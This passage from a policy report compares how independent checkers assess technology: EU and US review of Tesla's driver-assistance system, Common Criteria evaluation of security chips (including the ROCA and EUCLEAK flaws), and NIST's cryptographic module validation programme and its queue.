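Other member states can recognise the Dutch approval or wait for an EU-wide vote. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), published an unusually open account of its own review on 23 June. It studied the file together with Tesla and RDW, and for several years it had let the company's own drivers test the system on Finnish roads. Its overall view was positive, and it found that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it had not yet decided whether to recognise the approval, because it had several concerns:

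- A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to reach for it before steering, while it may be turning on its own.
- The system can overtake on two-way roads with bends and hills, although Tesla's manual warns that it doesn't work optimally on very curved roads.
- Drivers could set it to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla's justification was that the system sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car keeping strictly to it could disrupt traffic.
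- A system based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may cope badly with situations for which it has no training.
- Sensors and other parts wear out, and Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular inspections.

Most of these points come from knowing how people drive on Finnish roads and don't require more expertise in AI than RDW had. They suggest that a second authority with full access to the file can add something even when the first has worked carefully.

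An Estonian official also worried about speeding but said the country had approved FSD because drivers remain responsible, according to Just Auto. Denmark's road authority likewise stressed that drivers are responsible for keeping to the speed limit. This is legally correct, but it leaves open whether the system makes speeding more likely. Sweden was considering whether to oppose EU-wide approval.

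Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that RDW had eventually approved a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10% at Tesla's request. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, described these changes as a response to other authorities' reservations, and reported on 2 December that the Commission still thought more technical changes were needed. By then twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but Germany had not.

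EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a committee of national representatives had discussed the system at two meetings without voting and may vote on 15 December. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it passes, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other manufacturers could then use the technology too.

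Much therefore depends on one authority's assessment of one company's system. ETSC objects that the committee is in effect deciding EU policy on assisted driving behind closed doors, with no formal way for outsiders to be informed or to comment. RDW could keep Tesla's software and the raw data confidential and still publish its test scenarios, its criteria for a relevant incident and the size of the difference it found between cars with and without FSD.

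### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need an authority's approval before selling them. By law, the standards must be specific and objective. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that no federal regulation covers automated driving systems. A manufacturer can therefore certify a self-driving car's brakes and seat belts, but there is no federal standard for how well it drives.

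The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects after cars are sold. Its two FSD investigations, which ETSC cited in its letter, concern whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and whether it breaks traffic laws, such as by running red lights. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes.

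This arrangement needs fewer assessors, since nobody has to examine every system in advance, and the agency can learn from far more driving than RDW's 1.8 million kilometres. But people are exposed to a fault before anyone outside the company looks for it. The agency also needs engineers who can question a developer's account of its own software without a file built over 18 months to work from. NHTSA lost some of its automated driving specialists in the federal job cuts of early 2025. Losing them weakens the main outside check on these cars, because the system depends on investigations after sale.

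NHTSA led the American delegation in the UN negotiations, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't write the resulting rules into its own law. The agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as safety management, safety cases and testing methods. On 31 July 2026 it opened a public consultation that will run for a year and may be extended.

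## Smart cards and security chips: laboratories that attack products

Engineers who evaluate the chips in bank cards and passports have to try to break them, whereas those who tested diesel cars ran the cycle that the law prescribed. Chip makers, laboratories and public authorities have spent about 25 years working out how to do this. They share a list of attacks, score each attack with a points system, and have a routine for letting outsiders read secret designs. They have also certified chips with serious flaws dozens of times.

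### How a chip gets its certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. It grew out of the "Orange Book", an American standard from 1982, and a later European standard, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its protections. The developer then gives the target and supporting evidence to an evaluation laboratory, which is licensed to test product security for a certification scheme. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks for weaknesses. A certification authority, in Europe usually a public agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Germany's authority is the Federal Office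 for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British certification group but is unrelated to it. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A certificate is only as demanding as its security target. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) mention a version of Windows that was certified at a fairly high level on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. A buyer can learn little from that certificate about the security of a computer on the open internet.

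Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels. At a higher level, the developer supplies more evidence and the laboratory examines it more closely, but the product doesn't need more security features. A separate grade, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, shows how thoroughly the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.5, the product must withstand attackers with "high" attack potential, and the chips in passports and bank cards usually have to meet this grade.

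For many years, European countries ran their own Common Criteria schemes and recognised one another's certificates. Since February 2025 the EU has had a single scheme, called EUCC.

### What the laboratory sees

For a grade 5 evaluation, the laboratory typically receives the design documents, the source code, samples of the chip, and the developer's own tests and their results. The technical services that approved Volkswagen's cars had no comparable access.

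Chip makers agree to it partly because the rules set out how evaluators must treat each kind of secret. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts design information into classes. "Restricted" information may go to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. In the most tightly held class, "critical+", only a few individuals know the information, and evaluators normally read it on the developer's premises. The developer must consult the certification authority before showing it to anyone outside.

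Evaluators may also get special samples. An "open sample" lets them run their own test programs on the chip or switch off some of its protections. A "sample with known secrets" contains a key the evaluators already have, so they can tell whether an attack is getting closer to it. Both save time, because evaluators can find a weak spot without the protections in the way and then check whether they can still reach it on the normal chip. The laboratory has to explain which attack it has in mind before it asks for a sample, and the developer and the certification authority must agree.

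This is probably the most complete solution in any of these sectors to the problem of getting access to proprietary information. It works because there are few laboratories, the authority has already checked that they can keep secrets, and a chip maker that refuses access doesn't get a certificate.

### Scoring an attack

With enough time and money, someone can break almost any chip. Evaluators therefore estimate how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. They score this effort twice, once for working out and demonstrating the attack (identification) and once for repeating it on another chip using the first attacker's instructions (exploitation).

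| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from under an hour to over a month | 0–5 | 0–8 |
| Expertise, from layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the design, from public to critical+ | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Number of chips needed, from under 10 to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment, from none to several kinds of custom-built machine | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | 0–9 | Not allowed |

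ENISA allows extra points if an attack would take more than four months or if the chip's packaging is hard to remove. If an attack counts as "not practical", the chip gets the top rating whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, the evaluators add up both columns. A chip resists high attack potential if its easiest attack scores at least 31.

Suppose an expert (5 points) breaks a chip in three weeks (3), using restricted information (2), specialised equipment (3) and fewer than ten samples (0). Identification scores 13. A proficient attacker (2) then repeats the attack in a few days (4) with the same kind of equipment (4), which scores 10. The total is 23, and the chip fails. If the attack needed critical information and custom-built equipment, the scores would be 19 and 12, and the chip would pass with a total of exactly 31 even though the laboratory had broken it.

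The points are partly a matter of judgement, and one point can decide whether a product goes on sale. The laboratory must justify each score, the developer can challenge it, and the certification authority decides if they can't agree. The developer benefits from a higher total, so it matters that the authority employs people who can follow the technical argument.

The definition of an expert is also useful beyond chips. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings described in a manual. An expert can invent a technique or adapt a complicated one to a new target. By that standard, the engineers who ran the emissions cycle needed only to be proficient, while the West Virginia University team that tested the cars on the road were experts.

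### How the field keeps up with attackers

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), a group of specialists, maintains the shared list of attacks and the points table. Its members come from certification authorities, laboratories, developers and users, according to *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, a page by Eurosmart, the industry association that runs the group. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes how JHAS began as an informal group of the main companies in the smart card business. One of its directors works for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

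The public version of the list gives only a general outline of each family of attack, such as physically altering a chip, disturbing it while it calculates, or measuring its power consumption. Laboratories have to ask the certification authorities for detailed descriptions and reference scores. The worked examples use theoretical designs rather than real products, partly to protect hardware developers, according to Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*. An evaluator who relies on an example still has to demonstrate the attack.

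Evaluators must consider every attack on the list but needn't carry out all of them. The laboratory selects the relevant ones with the authority's agreement. ENISA says the list isn't exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks too.

The scores can fall as knowledge of attacks spreads. When a laboratory invents an attack, the months spent developing it count towards the total. Later the authorities agree on a date after which those months no longer count, because other attackers could know the method by then. A chip that scored 33 one year could therefore score 28 a few years later without any change. Few other certification systems have such a direct way of making the same product harder to approve as attackers improve.

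The group's weakness is that its members depend on one another. They include both laboratories and the developers who pay them, while the academics who find many of the new attacks can't see the confidential part of the list. Some secrecy makes sense because publishing all the details would help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the list has gaps.

A laboratory that wants to work at the highest EU assurance level needs three kinds of approval. The first is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for the EUCC* (2025) explains how accreditors should interpret that standard for security evaluation laboratories, officially called ITSEFs. The second is authorisation by the national cybersecurity authority, which interviews the staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The third is the certification authority's supervision of each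 evaluation. The third is the most valuable, because that authority sees the reasoning behind every certificate.

Staff competence has its own standard, ISO/IEC 19896. ENISA (2024) explained to accreditors that, under EUCC, laboratories and certification bodies should use the competence levels and appraisal method in its first part. Evaluators' knowledge, skills, experience and education should follow the third part. A laboratory may use another system if it can show that the system meets the same aims. The new edition of the third part, published in 2025, covers people who review evaluations as well as those who carry them out. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), slides from Spain's accreditor, had listed the competence of certification bodies as a point to settle once the revision was available.

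### ROCA

In 2017 five researchers showed that a widely used library from the German company Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, generated weak RSA keys. An RSA key pair consists of a public key, which the owner can give to anyone, and a private key, which the chip keeps secret. Infineon's library chose the secret numbers behind its keys with too little randomness, so an attacker with enough computing time could calculate some private keys from the public ones without touching the card. The researchers had no access to Infineon's source code. Two of them, Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas of Masaryk University in Brno, later worked on sec-certs.

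The researchers told Infineon before they published, so that it could correct its software and large customers could prepare. But the warning was passed on poorly. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed what happened in Estonia, whose identity cards contained an affected chip. On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian e-health provider notified all EU member states. Its notice named two smart card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their cards.

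The certificates didn't identify every affected product. Starting from the two named products, Janovsky and colleagues could trace two certified Infineon chips and then more than a hundred certificates that cited them. This search missed Estonia's card, because the certificates recorded which chip a card contained, and Estonia's card used a different chip with the same flawed software library.

The German office kept certifying one of those two chips, the M7892 B11, and issued the fifth and last certificate for it in 2020. By then everyone involved had good reason to distrust Infineon's cryptographic software, but the chip still contained the flaw later known as EUCLEAK.

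### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's library leaked information when it made digital signatures by another common method, ECDSA. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with a secret number, and the variation could be detected in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who held the device for a few minutes could later work out its private key and copy the device. Thomas Roche, of the Montpellier security company NinjaLab, had no source code from Infineon. He used an electromagnetic probe, an oscilloscope, and an older programmable smart card, sold on the open market, with a chip similar to the one in the YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites.

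The attack needs physical access, skill and costly equipment, so Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect them from fake login pages. The product should nevertheless have failed a grade 5 evaluation. A rough scoring with ENISA's table gives 5 points for more than a month's work, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Repeating the attack adds 3 for work done within a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for the equipment, which brings the total to 22. Harsher assumptions about the time, the expertise and the programmable card raise it to about 28. An official rating could differ by a few points, but reaching the 31 needed to pass would take generous scoring.

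Roche contacted Infineon, its customer Yubico, and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version on 6 May. Infineon told Roche on 26 July that it had a working correction. As far as NinjaLab knew, the correction had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when he published on 3 September. A certificate covers one fixed version of a product, so the flawed library's certificates did not cover the corrected one.

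Heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that the German office said publicly that month that the country's identity cards and passports were safe, because they don't combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. The office then issued three new certificates for TPMs, the security chips in computers, with updated software. A spokesperson said the analysis of other products was continuing, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But nobody can update the software on older YubiKeys, and Yubico reportedly turned down individual requests for a replacement.

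Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025, according to the conference slides *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025). The slides show twelve new certificates issued since the disclosure and label nine of them "Vulnerable ECC Library". They don't explain whether those nine certificates still cover the flawed code or warn users against it. Roche knew of no corrected version for the oldest family of chips, which is used in the YubiKey.

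The attack became much easier after publication. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how engineers at NCC Group, a security company, reproduced it in two weeks with some homemade equipment. Roche's project had taken two years, with long pauses. The two columns of the points table are meant to capture this difference.

### Why so many evaluations missed it

The library had contained the flaw for about 14 years. In that time, by Roche's count, authorities issued 77 certification reports for 18 Infineon chips. Most were at grade 5, though the TPMs had grade 4. If each evaluation had an independent chance $p$ of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be

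$$(1-p)^{77}$$

With $p = 5\%$ this is about 2%. So each evaluation had a far smaller chance than 5%, the evaluations weren't independent, or, probably, both.

Lack of time matters mainly because it discourages evaluators from examining steps they don't suspect. ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip from scratch is about three person-months, after the vulnerability analysis on paper, and in that time the laboratory has to deal with everything on the list that applies to the chip. The longest part of Roche's project went into reconstructing how Infineon's code performed the calculation. A laboratory with the source code could have read that, so three months should have been enough for somebody who suspected this step.

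Reuse of earlier results explains the large number of reports better. On average each chip had more than four certification reports, and one pair of chips had seven between 2015 and 2024. A new round presumably concentrates on what has changed and gives unchanged code little attention. When a company builds a card on a certified chip, the laboratory that evaluates the card also relies on the chip's results, and ENISA tells the laboratory not to use open samples to repeat the chip's evaluation. Reuse saves a lot of money by avoiding identical tests, but it means that the 77 reports may represent only a handful of new examinations of the library.

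The most convincing explanation for why even the fresh looks failed is that evaluators shared the assumption that the flawed step was safe. They had long known that timing and electromagnetic emissions can reveal secrets, and the public list covers both. But the flawed step used a standard mathematical procedure, the extended Euclidean algorithm, and Roche found no earlier published attack of this kind on it. According to a 2020 paper that he quotes, another cryptographic library used the procedure as a protected option, and experts considered it safe in that context. Infineon had also disguised the secret number with a random one, but the random number was too short. An evaluator who saw a respected procedure and a protective measure could easily have moved on, and additional laboratories relying on the same list and the same reading would have made the same mistake.

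ROCA seems to fit this explanation too. Evaluators who focus on what leaks from a chip might not generate many keys and look for patterns in them, although that takes no special access.

It is harder to say whether evaluators had lost curiosity about a product they had seen many times, because the detailed evaluation reports are confidential and outsiders can't tell which steps anyone examined. Roche's timeline does suggest that freedom to return to a problem matters. His attack failed in 2023 and he closed the project that summer, then reopened it in early 2024 and succeeded by March. A laboratory in the same position would have delivered its report in 2023 and started on the next contract. Certification authorities could give evaluators some of this freedom by reserving a few weeks of each repeat evaluation for code that nobody has examined recently, or by sending the chip to a different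 laboratory every few years.

The known failures may also make laboratories look worse than they are. If an evaluator finds a flaw, the developer corrects it before the certificate is issued and the public never hears of it, so nobody outside the system knows how many flaws laboratories have caught.

### What certificates say about later vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure the value of certification across all products. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, including some for chips, and wrote software that matched the products with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The software also processes documents from the separate American programme for cryptographic modules.

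The software linked 362 certified products, about 7%, to at least one known flaw. This is a lower bound because only 684 of the products matched any product name in the database. Among those 684, the share is 53%, which is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product is more likely to appear in the database if somebody has already found a flaw in it.

About 41% of the flaws were public before the product got its certificate, and the rest came to light afterwards. The software compares names and version numbers, so the 41% may include some flaws that the developer had already repaired. The most common types, such as writing past the end of allotted memory, were similar to those in open-source software.

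They then used a rank correlation to compare the depth of the evaluation with the flaws found while the certificate was valid. A rank correlation runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they always rise together.

| Measure of the evaluation | Number of flaws | Average severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis grade | −0.08 | −0.34 |
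| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products with deeper evaluations had about as many known flaws as others, but the flaws tended to be less serious. This is modest evidence in favour of evaluation, but it doesn't show that the laboratories caused the difference. Products that go through deep evaluations are often simpler, and their developers may be more careful to begin with.

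Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of this comparison because the database linked only 23 certified cards to any flaw, and those involved just two flaws, ROCA and one that NinjaLab had found in chips from another maker, NXP. The smart card industry doesn't use the database as its main way of reporting problems. So nobody can yet calculate how often certified smart cards, the most thoroughly evaluated products, turn out to be insecure.

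The team also read 25 updates to certificates for products with known flaws. In one product, three flaws that had been public before its first certificate took three years to correct. Several other updates described a flaw as outside the certified part of the product, and the reasons are in a report that the public can't see.

### From chips to everything with software

Security chips are easier to evaluate than most technologies. Manufacturers keep them simple on purpose so that evaluators can examine the whole product, and they accept that certification delays new versions. Roche notes that their hardware can seem outdated as a result. Ordinary software is larger and changes faster. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry group that writes specifications for secure devices, describes an effort to apply the chip community's points system to software.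 The problems its experts have to solve include the amount of code to analyse in a limited time and the long list of public vulnerabilities to check.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will bring testing bodies into a much wider market. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which covers most devices and software on sale in the EU, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can assess ordinary products themselves, but must involve a notified body for some more sensitive kinds, such as firewalls.

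The Act requires assessors to have sound technical and vocational training, satisfactory knowledge of the assessments they carry out, an understanding of the security requirements and standards, and the ability to write certificates and reports. ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) adds detail to help national authorities apply these requirements consistently, but it isn't binding.

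ENISA says every evaluator should understand the principles of cybersecurity, common vulnerabilities and how companies develop the kind of product they evaluate. Deep technical knowledge of a particular product can be spread across the team. The person who reviews the report and decides on the certificate must be independent of the evaluators and know most of what they know, but doesn't need to be able to carry out the tests. Dividing knowledge this way is more realistic than expecting one person to master cryptography, software testing and auditing.

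It also accepts several routes into the job, because few universities teach conformity assessment and many practitioners learned security at work. In its example, an auditor of a manufacturer's quality system needs two years of practice after a master's degree in cybersecurity, or six after a bachelor's degree in a related subject. Each route includes two years as a junior auditor. A penetration tester, who looks for ways to break into a product, could qualify with a master's degree in computer science or electronics, training on the equipment, and at least a year of learning on the job that includes three relevant evaluations.

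A stricter legal requirement applies to the team that audits a manufacturer's quality system, which must include someone with experience as an assessor in that product field and technology. ENISA warns that this may hold the auditor to a higher standard than someone who evaluates the product itself. The requirement could also be hard to meet for kinds of product that nobody has had to assess before, as notified bodies find with new medical devices.

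The more specific technical skills depend on standards that are still being written. Until those exist, ENISA would judge testers against the evaluation method their own organisation has defined. The first European standard to support the Act was not published until 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A body that hired and trained staff before then had to guess what they would be testing.

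This may be one reason why notified bodies have been slow to appear. The rules on them have applied since 11 June 2026, and under the Act member states must try to have enough of them by 11 December. European Accreditation expected enough to be operating before December. On 8 September the EU's register listed none, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the Act. Some may have been designated since, and organisations that already evaluate chips or software have a head start. But a penetration tester who began ENISA's one-year route in December 2026 would finish just as the Act's main obligations take effect.

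## Cryptographic modules: examined testers, automated tests and a queue

ENISA's guidance bases its assessment of cybersecurity testers mainly on their degrees and supervised practice. The United States and Canada require cryptographic product testers to pass an examination. Their programme also automates part of the checking. In October 2025, the queue for a certificate after a laboratory submitted its report was more than a year long.

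### What the programme validates

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, makes digital signatures or manages secret keys. It can be a chip, a secure box in a data centre or a software library, such as the one used by programs written in Go. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), NIST's handbook for accrediting testing laboratories, notes that hundreds of products may rely on a small number of modules.

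NIST and its Canadian partner announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995. Until then, each government office needed its own experts to judge encryption products, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). The programme checks modules against FIPS 140, a US federal standard with four security levels. The third version, FIPS 140-3, has replaced FIPS 140-2.

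US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted with any other module as "unprotected plaintext", however good the encryption is. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules.

The developer hires an accredited laboratory, which reads the documents and source code, runs the module and, for hardware, tries to open the casing. For each requirement, the test standard specifies what the developer must supply and what the tester must do with it. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, whose reviewers send back questions until they are satisfied, then issue a certificate.

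Testers therefore mostly check that a module meets written requirements, while the laboratories that attack chips look for any way to break them. The two jobs overlap at the top two security levels, where some tests require skill in measuring the information a chip leaks.

### The examination

A tester must pass an examination in six subjects:

- physical security
- authentication, user roles and the operating environment
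- algorithms and the tests a module runs on itself
- establishing keys between two parties
- managing keys
- evidence of secure development, which the standard calls security assurances

Pearson VUE, an outside company, runs the certification exam, and laboratories register their own staff, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Validation Program (CVP) Certification Exam Information* (2016). Testers retake the exam every four years, or sooner if the standard changes substantially.

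Only certified testers may test modules, except that a trainee may do so if a certified tester supervises and takes responsibility for the results. Anyone who signs reports must also pass the exam. NIST won't schedule a new laboratory's first visit until at least two of its staff have passed, and the laboratory must keep at least two certified testers from then on. It must report staff changes within 30 days. A laboratory with only two certified testers can lose its accreditation for this work if one leaves.

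The examination sets one standard for every laboratory, whereas ISO/IEC 17025 lets each one define competence for itself. But passing the examination is the only condition for certification, so a tester can qualify without having tested a module. The examination also can't show much about whether a tester would notice a kind of flaw nobody has described.

NIST tests that ability a little better in the laboratory as a whole. During the visit, assessors quiz the staff together and watch whether one person answers everything. Afterwards they give the laboratory a module with deliberate faults, and sometimes deliberately incomplete documents. The laboratory has to find the faults, ask for what is missing and write a full report. Because NIST planted the faults, it can check the results without comparing them with those of other laboratories, but the test covers only faults NIST has thought of.

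NIST also uses every later report to assess the laboratory. Poor reports earn penalty points, and NIST suspends a laboratory that collects 12 points within two years. After its first year, a laboratory must submit at least three reports every two years and at least one each year, which keeps its testers in practice. Few other accreditors see so much of a testing body's work. NIST also receives every examination result, so it could check whether testers with higher scores write better reports, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

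A laboratory can't test a module that its staff helped to design, document or build, but a developer may own a laboratory and have it test the developer's products if the two are organisationally independent. In December 2025, NIST issued *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* to clarify which laboratories count as developer-owned.

### How a server tests an algorithm

Before the laboratory can finish its report, the module has to show that it calculates correctly. This step is almost fully automatic:

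1. The laboratory tells a NIST server which algorithms the module offers and with what settings, such as the key lengths.
2. The server generates a set of inputs and sends them to the laboratory.
3. A small program feeds the inputs to the module and records its answers.
4. The laboratory returns the answers, and the server compares them with the correct ones.
5. If they all match, NIST issues an algorithm certificate, which the laboratory cites in its report on the module.

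For example, a test might give the module the text "abc" and the algorithm SHA-256, which turns any message into a fixed-length fingerprint. The correct answer begins with ba7816bf. A module that gets one step wrong will almost certainly produce a completely different answer, so nobody has to interpret the result.

The server can only try a sample of inputs. If a bug affects a proportion $p$ of them, the chance that $n$ random inputs reveal it is

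$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Testing 10,000 random inputs gives about a 1% chance of finding a bug that affects one input in a million. Inputs chosen to cause trouble, such as empty or very long messages, improve the odds of finding common programming mistakes.

A module can also produce only correct outputs and still be insecure. The Infineon library behind EUCLEAK made valid signatures while leaking the key through its timing. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an article on a technology blog, lists other weaknesses in validated modules. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had approved and later withdrew. Another affected a certified YubiKey, where the self-tests required by FIPS caused a flaw that made the device weaker than the ordinary model.

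### The queue

The programme was already warning of a "significant backlog" on its website when it began to accept modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. From April 2022 it accepted FIPS 140-2 reports only if they didn't extend a certificate's life, so developers who wanted an extension had to meet the new standard.

In June 2024 NIST introduced interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. They lasted two years instead of five and were based on a less rigorous review. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, a notice from a testing laboratory, described the queue as much improved by late 2024.

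Lawlor (2025) was less positive in conference slides from the testing company Lightship Security. He put the wait in October 2025 at 13 to 15 months and judged that the 2024 measures had not shortened it significantly. Both accounts can be true, because NIST dealt with the interim requests first while newer submissions waited. Lawlor reported that NIST planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as simple software, and aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and remove it by mid-2026.

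NIST had lost staff in 2025, and in March 2026 it hired a contractor to support the validation work for three years, as OrangeSlices AI's *Electrosoft wins NIST Cryptographic Validation Program (CVP) Support task* (2026) reported. By 30 November 2026 the programme had 181 modules in hand. NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives the stage of 172 of them:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a review to start | 13 |
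| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering the reviewers' comments | 52 |
| Programme considering the laboratory's answers | 19 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to resubmit | 13 |
| Fees or final paperwork | 6 |

NIST roughly met its target, at most a few months late. Nine of the 13 modules waiting for a review had entered that stage since late October. The other four, all from the SK hynix group, had been waiting since 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee, so a lack of reviewers may not explain their wait. No module had been in the review stage for more than about four months.

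The dates restart at each stage, so they understate the total time. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the programme was still working through comments on it.

Much of the delay now occurs outside the government. More than a third of the listed modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer or resubmit, often with the developer's help. Another 226 were still at laboratories on 28 November, according to NIST's *IUT List*, and about 30 of them had been there since 2024. Some of those may be abandoned projects, since NIST publishes the list as a marketing service for developers and doesn't know when a report will arrive. Even so, hiring more government reviewers would do little to speed up modules that have been at a laboratory for two years.

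On 21 September 2026 the programme moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies can keep those modules in existing systems but can't put them in new ones. Around the same time, the two-year interim certificates began to expire, so developers who took the quick route in 2024 have needed a full validation to keep their modules on the active list.

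*When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 in December, of which only 23 covered either of two main algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added both algorithms in April 2025, and its validated version received a certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. By then, browsers were already using such algorithms to set up secure connections. Agencies could face a deadline for adopting the new cryptography when there were hardly any products they were allowed to buy.

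### Automating the rest

Kent, Fussell and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, attribute the delays to the number of modules and the pace of software releases. NIST has been working with laboratories and with companies such as Cisco and Amazon Web Services to extend automation from algorithms to whole modules. Laboratories would submit structured evidence to a server, which could check it without a reviewer reading every page.

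The project divides the tester's work into reviewing documents, inspecting source code and running the module. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* leaves out physical security tests, such as checking whether someone can peel off a tamper-proof sticker without leaving a trace. An experienced tester has to do that check by hand.

Software can easily check that a report answers every requirement, that its algorithm certificates exist and that the module rejects a wrong password. Checking that the source code does what the documents claim is harder to automate. A tester also has to judge whether the module's source of randomness is unpredictable, and decide what to do when a new design doesn't fit the requirements. The laboratory can ask the programme for official guidance on such a design, but it first has to recognise the problem. AI models that read code well may take over some of this work,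 though someone would still have to be responsible for their mistakes.

Automation is therefore most useful if reviewers spend the time it saves on difficult modules. If NIST instead reviews less, it will find fewer errors in laboratories' reports, and the penalty points will be a weaker guide to who is competent.

The project has produced a working demonstration. NIST (2026) published a draft guide to it on 15 April and planned no further updates. Later that month a NIST official was due to present a plan for bringing the system into use, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. Because the system is still a demonstration, the queue has shrunk mostly through interim certificates, narrower reviews and extra staff.

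### The certified version or the repaired one

Suppose an agency uses version 3.5.9 of OpenSSL's validated software, and someone publishes a serious flaw in it. The developers release a corrected version within days, but, as with Infineon's library, the certificate doesn't cover it. The agency can keep the certified version, which attackers now know how to break, or install the corrected one, which the rules treat as providing no encryption.

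The repaired version is usually the safer choice, because the original flaw is real and public, while a small correction may not have broken anything else. Validation exists to catch the cases where it has, and a mistake in how a module generates keys can go unnoticed for years, as ROCA did. Letting agencies run a corrected version for a fixed period while the laboratory tests it would limit both risks.

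NIST's manual has a separate submission route for modules with published vulnerabilities, so the programme recognises the problem. The public lists don't show which modules took that route or how much time it saves.

Other changes can take a product outside its certificate. Hurst notes that many customers depend on a manufacturer that has built the library into its own program, so updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't affect that program. Running the same module on an operating system the laboratory didn't test also puts it outside the tested configuration. To avoid repeating work, OpenSSL lets other companies obtain a certificate in their own name for the unchanged module.

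Some buyers apparently want the certificate more than the configuration it covers. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of his company's customers for certified key-storage hardware switched the certified mode off. This is only one person's estimate, but it is consistent with a rule that restricts what agencies buy more tightly than what they run.

Developers who release new versions every year may never catch up. At the end of November 2026, reviewers were still working on Apple's cryptographic modules for version 26 of its operating systems, while the modules for version 27 had been at a laboratory since October.

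## What studies of inspectors show about training, experience and pay

Economists have measured how training, experience and pay affect what inspectors find in fields such as factory emissions, drug manufacturing and company accounts. Their studies help to distinguish inspectors who did not know enough to find a problem from those who had reasons not to look for it or report it.

### Who pays the checker

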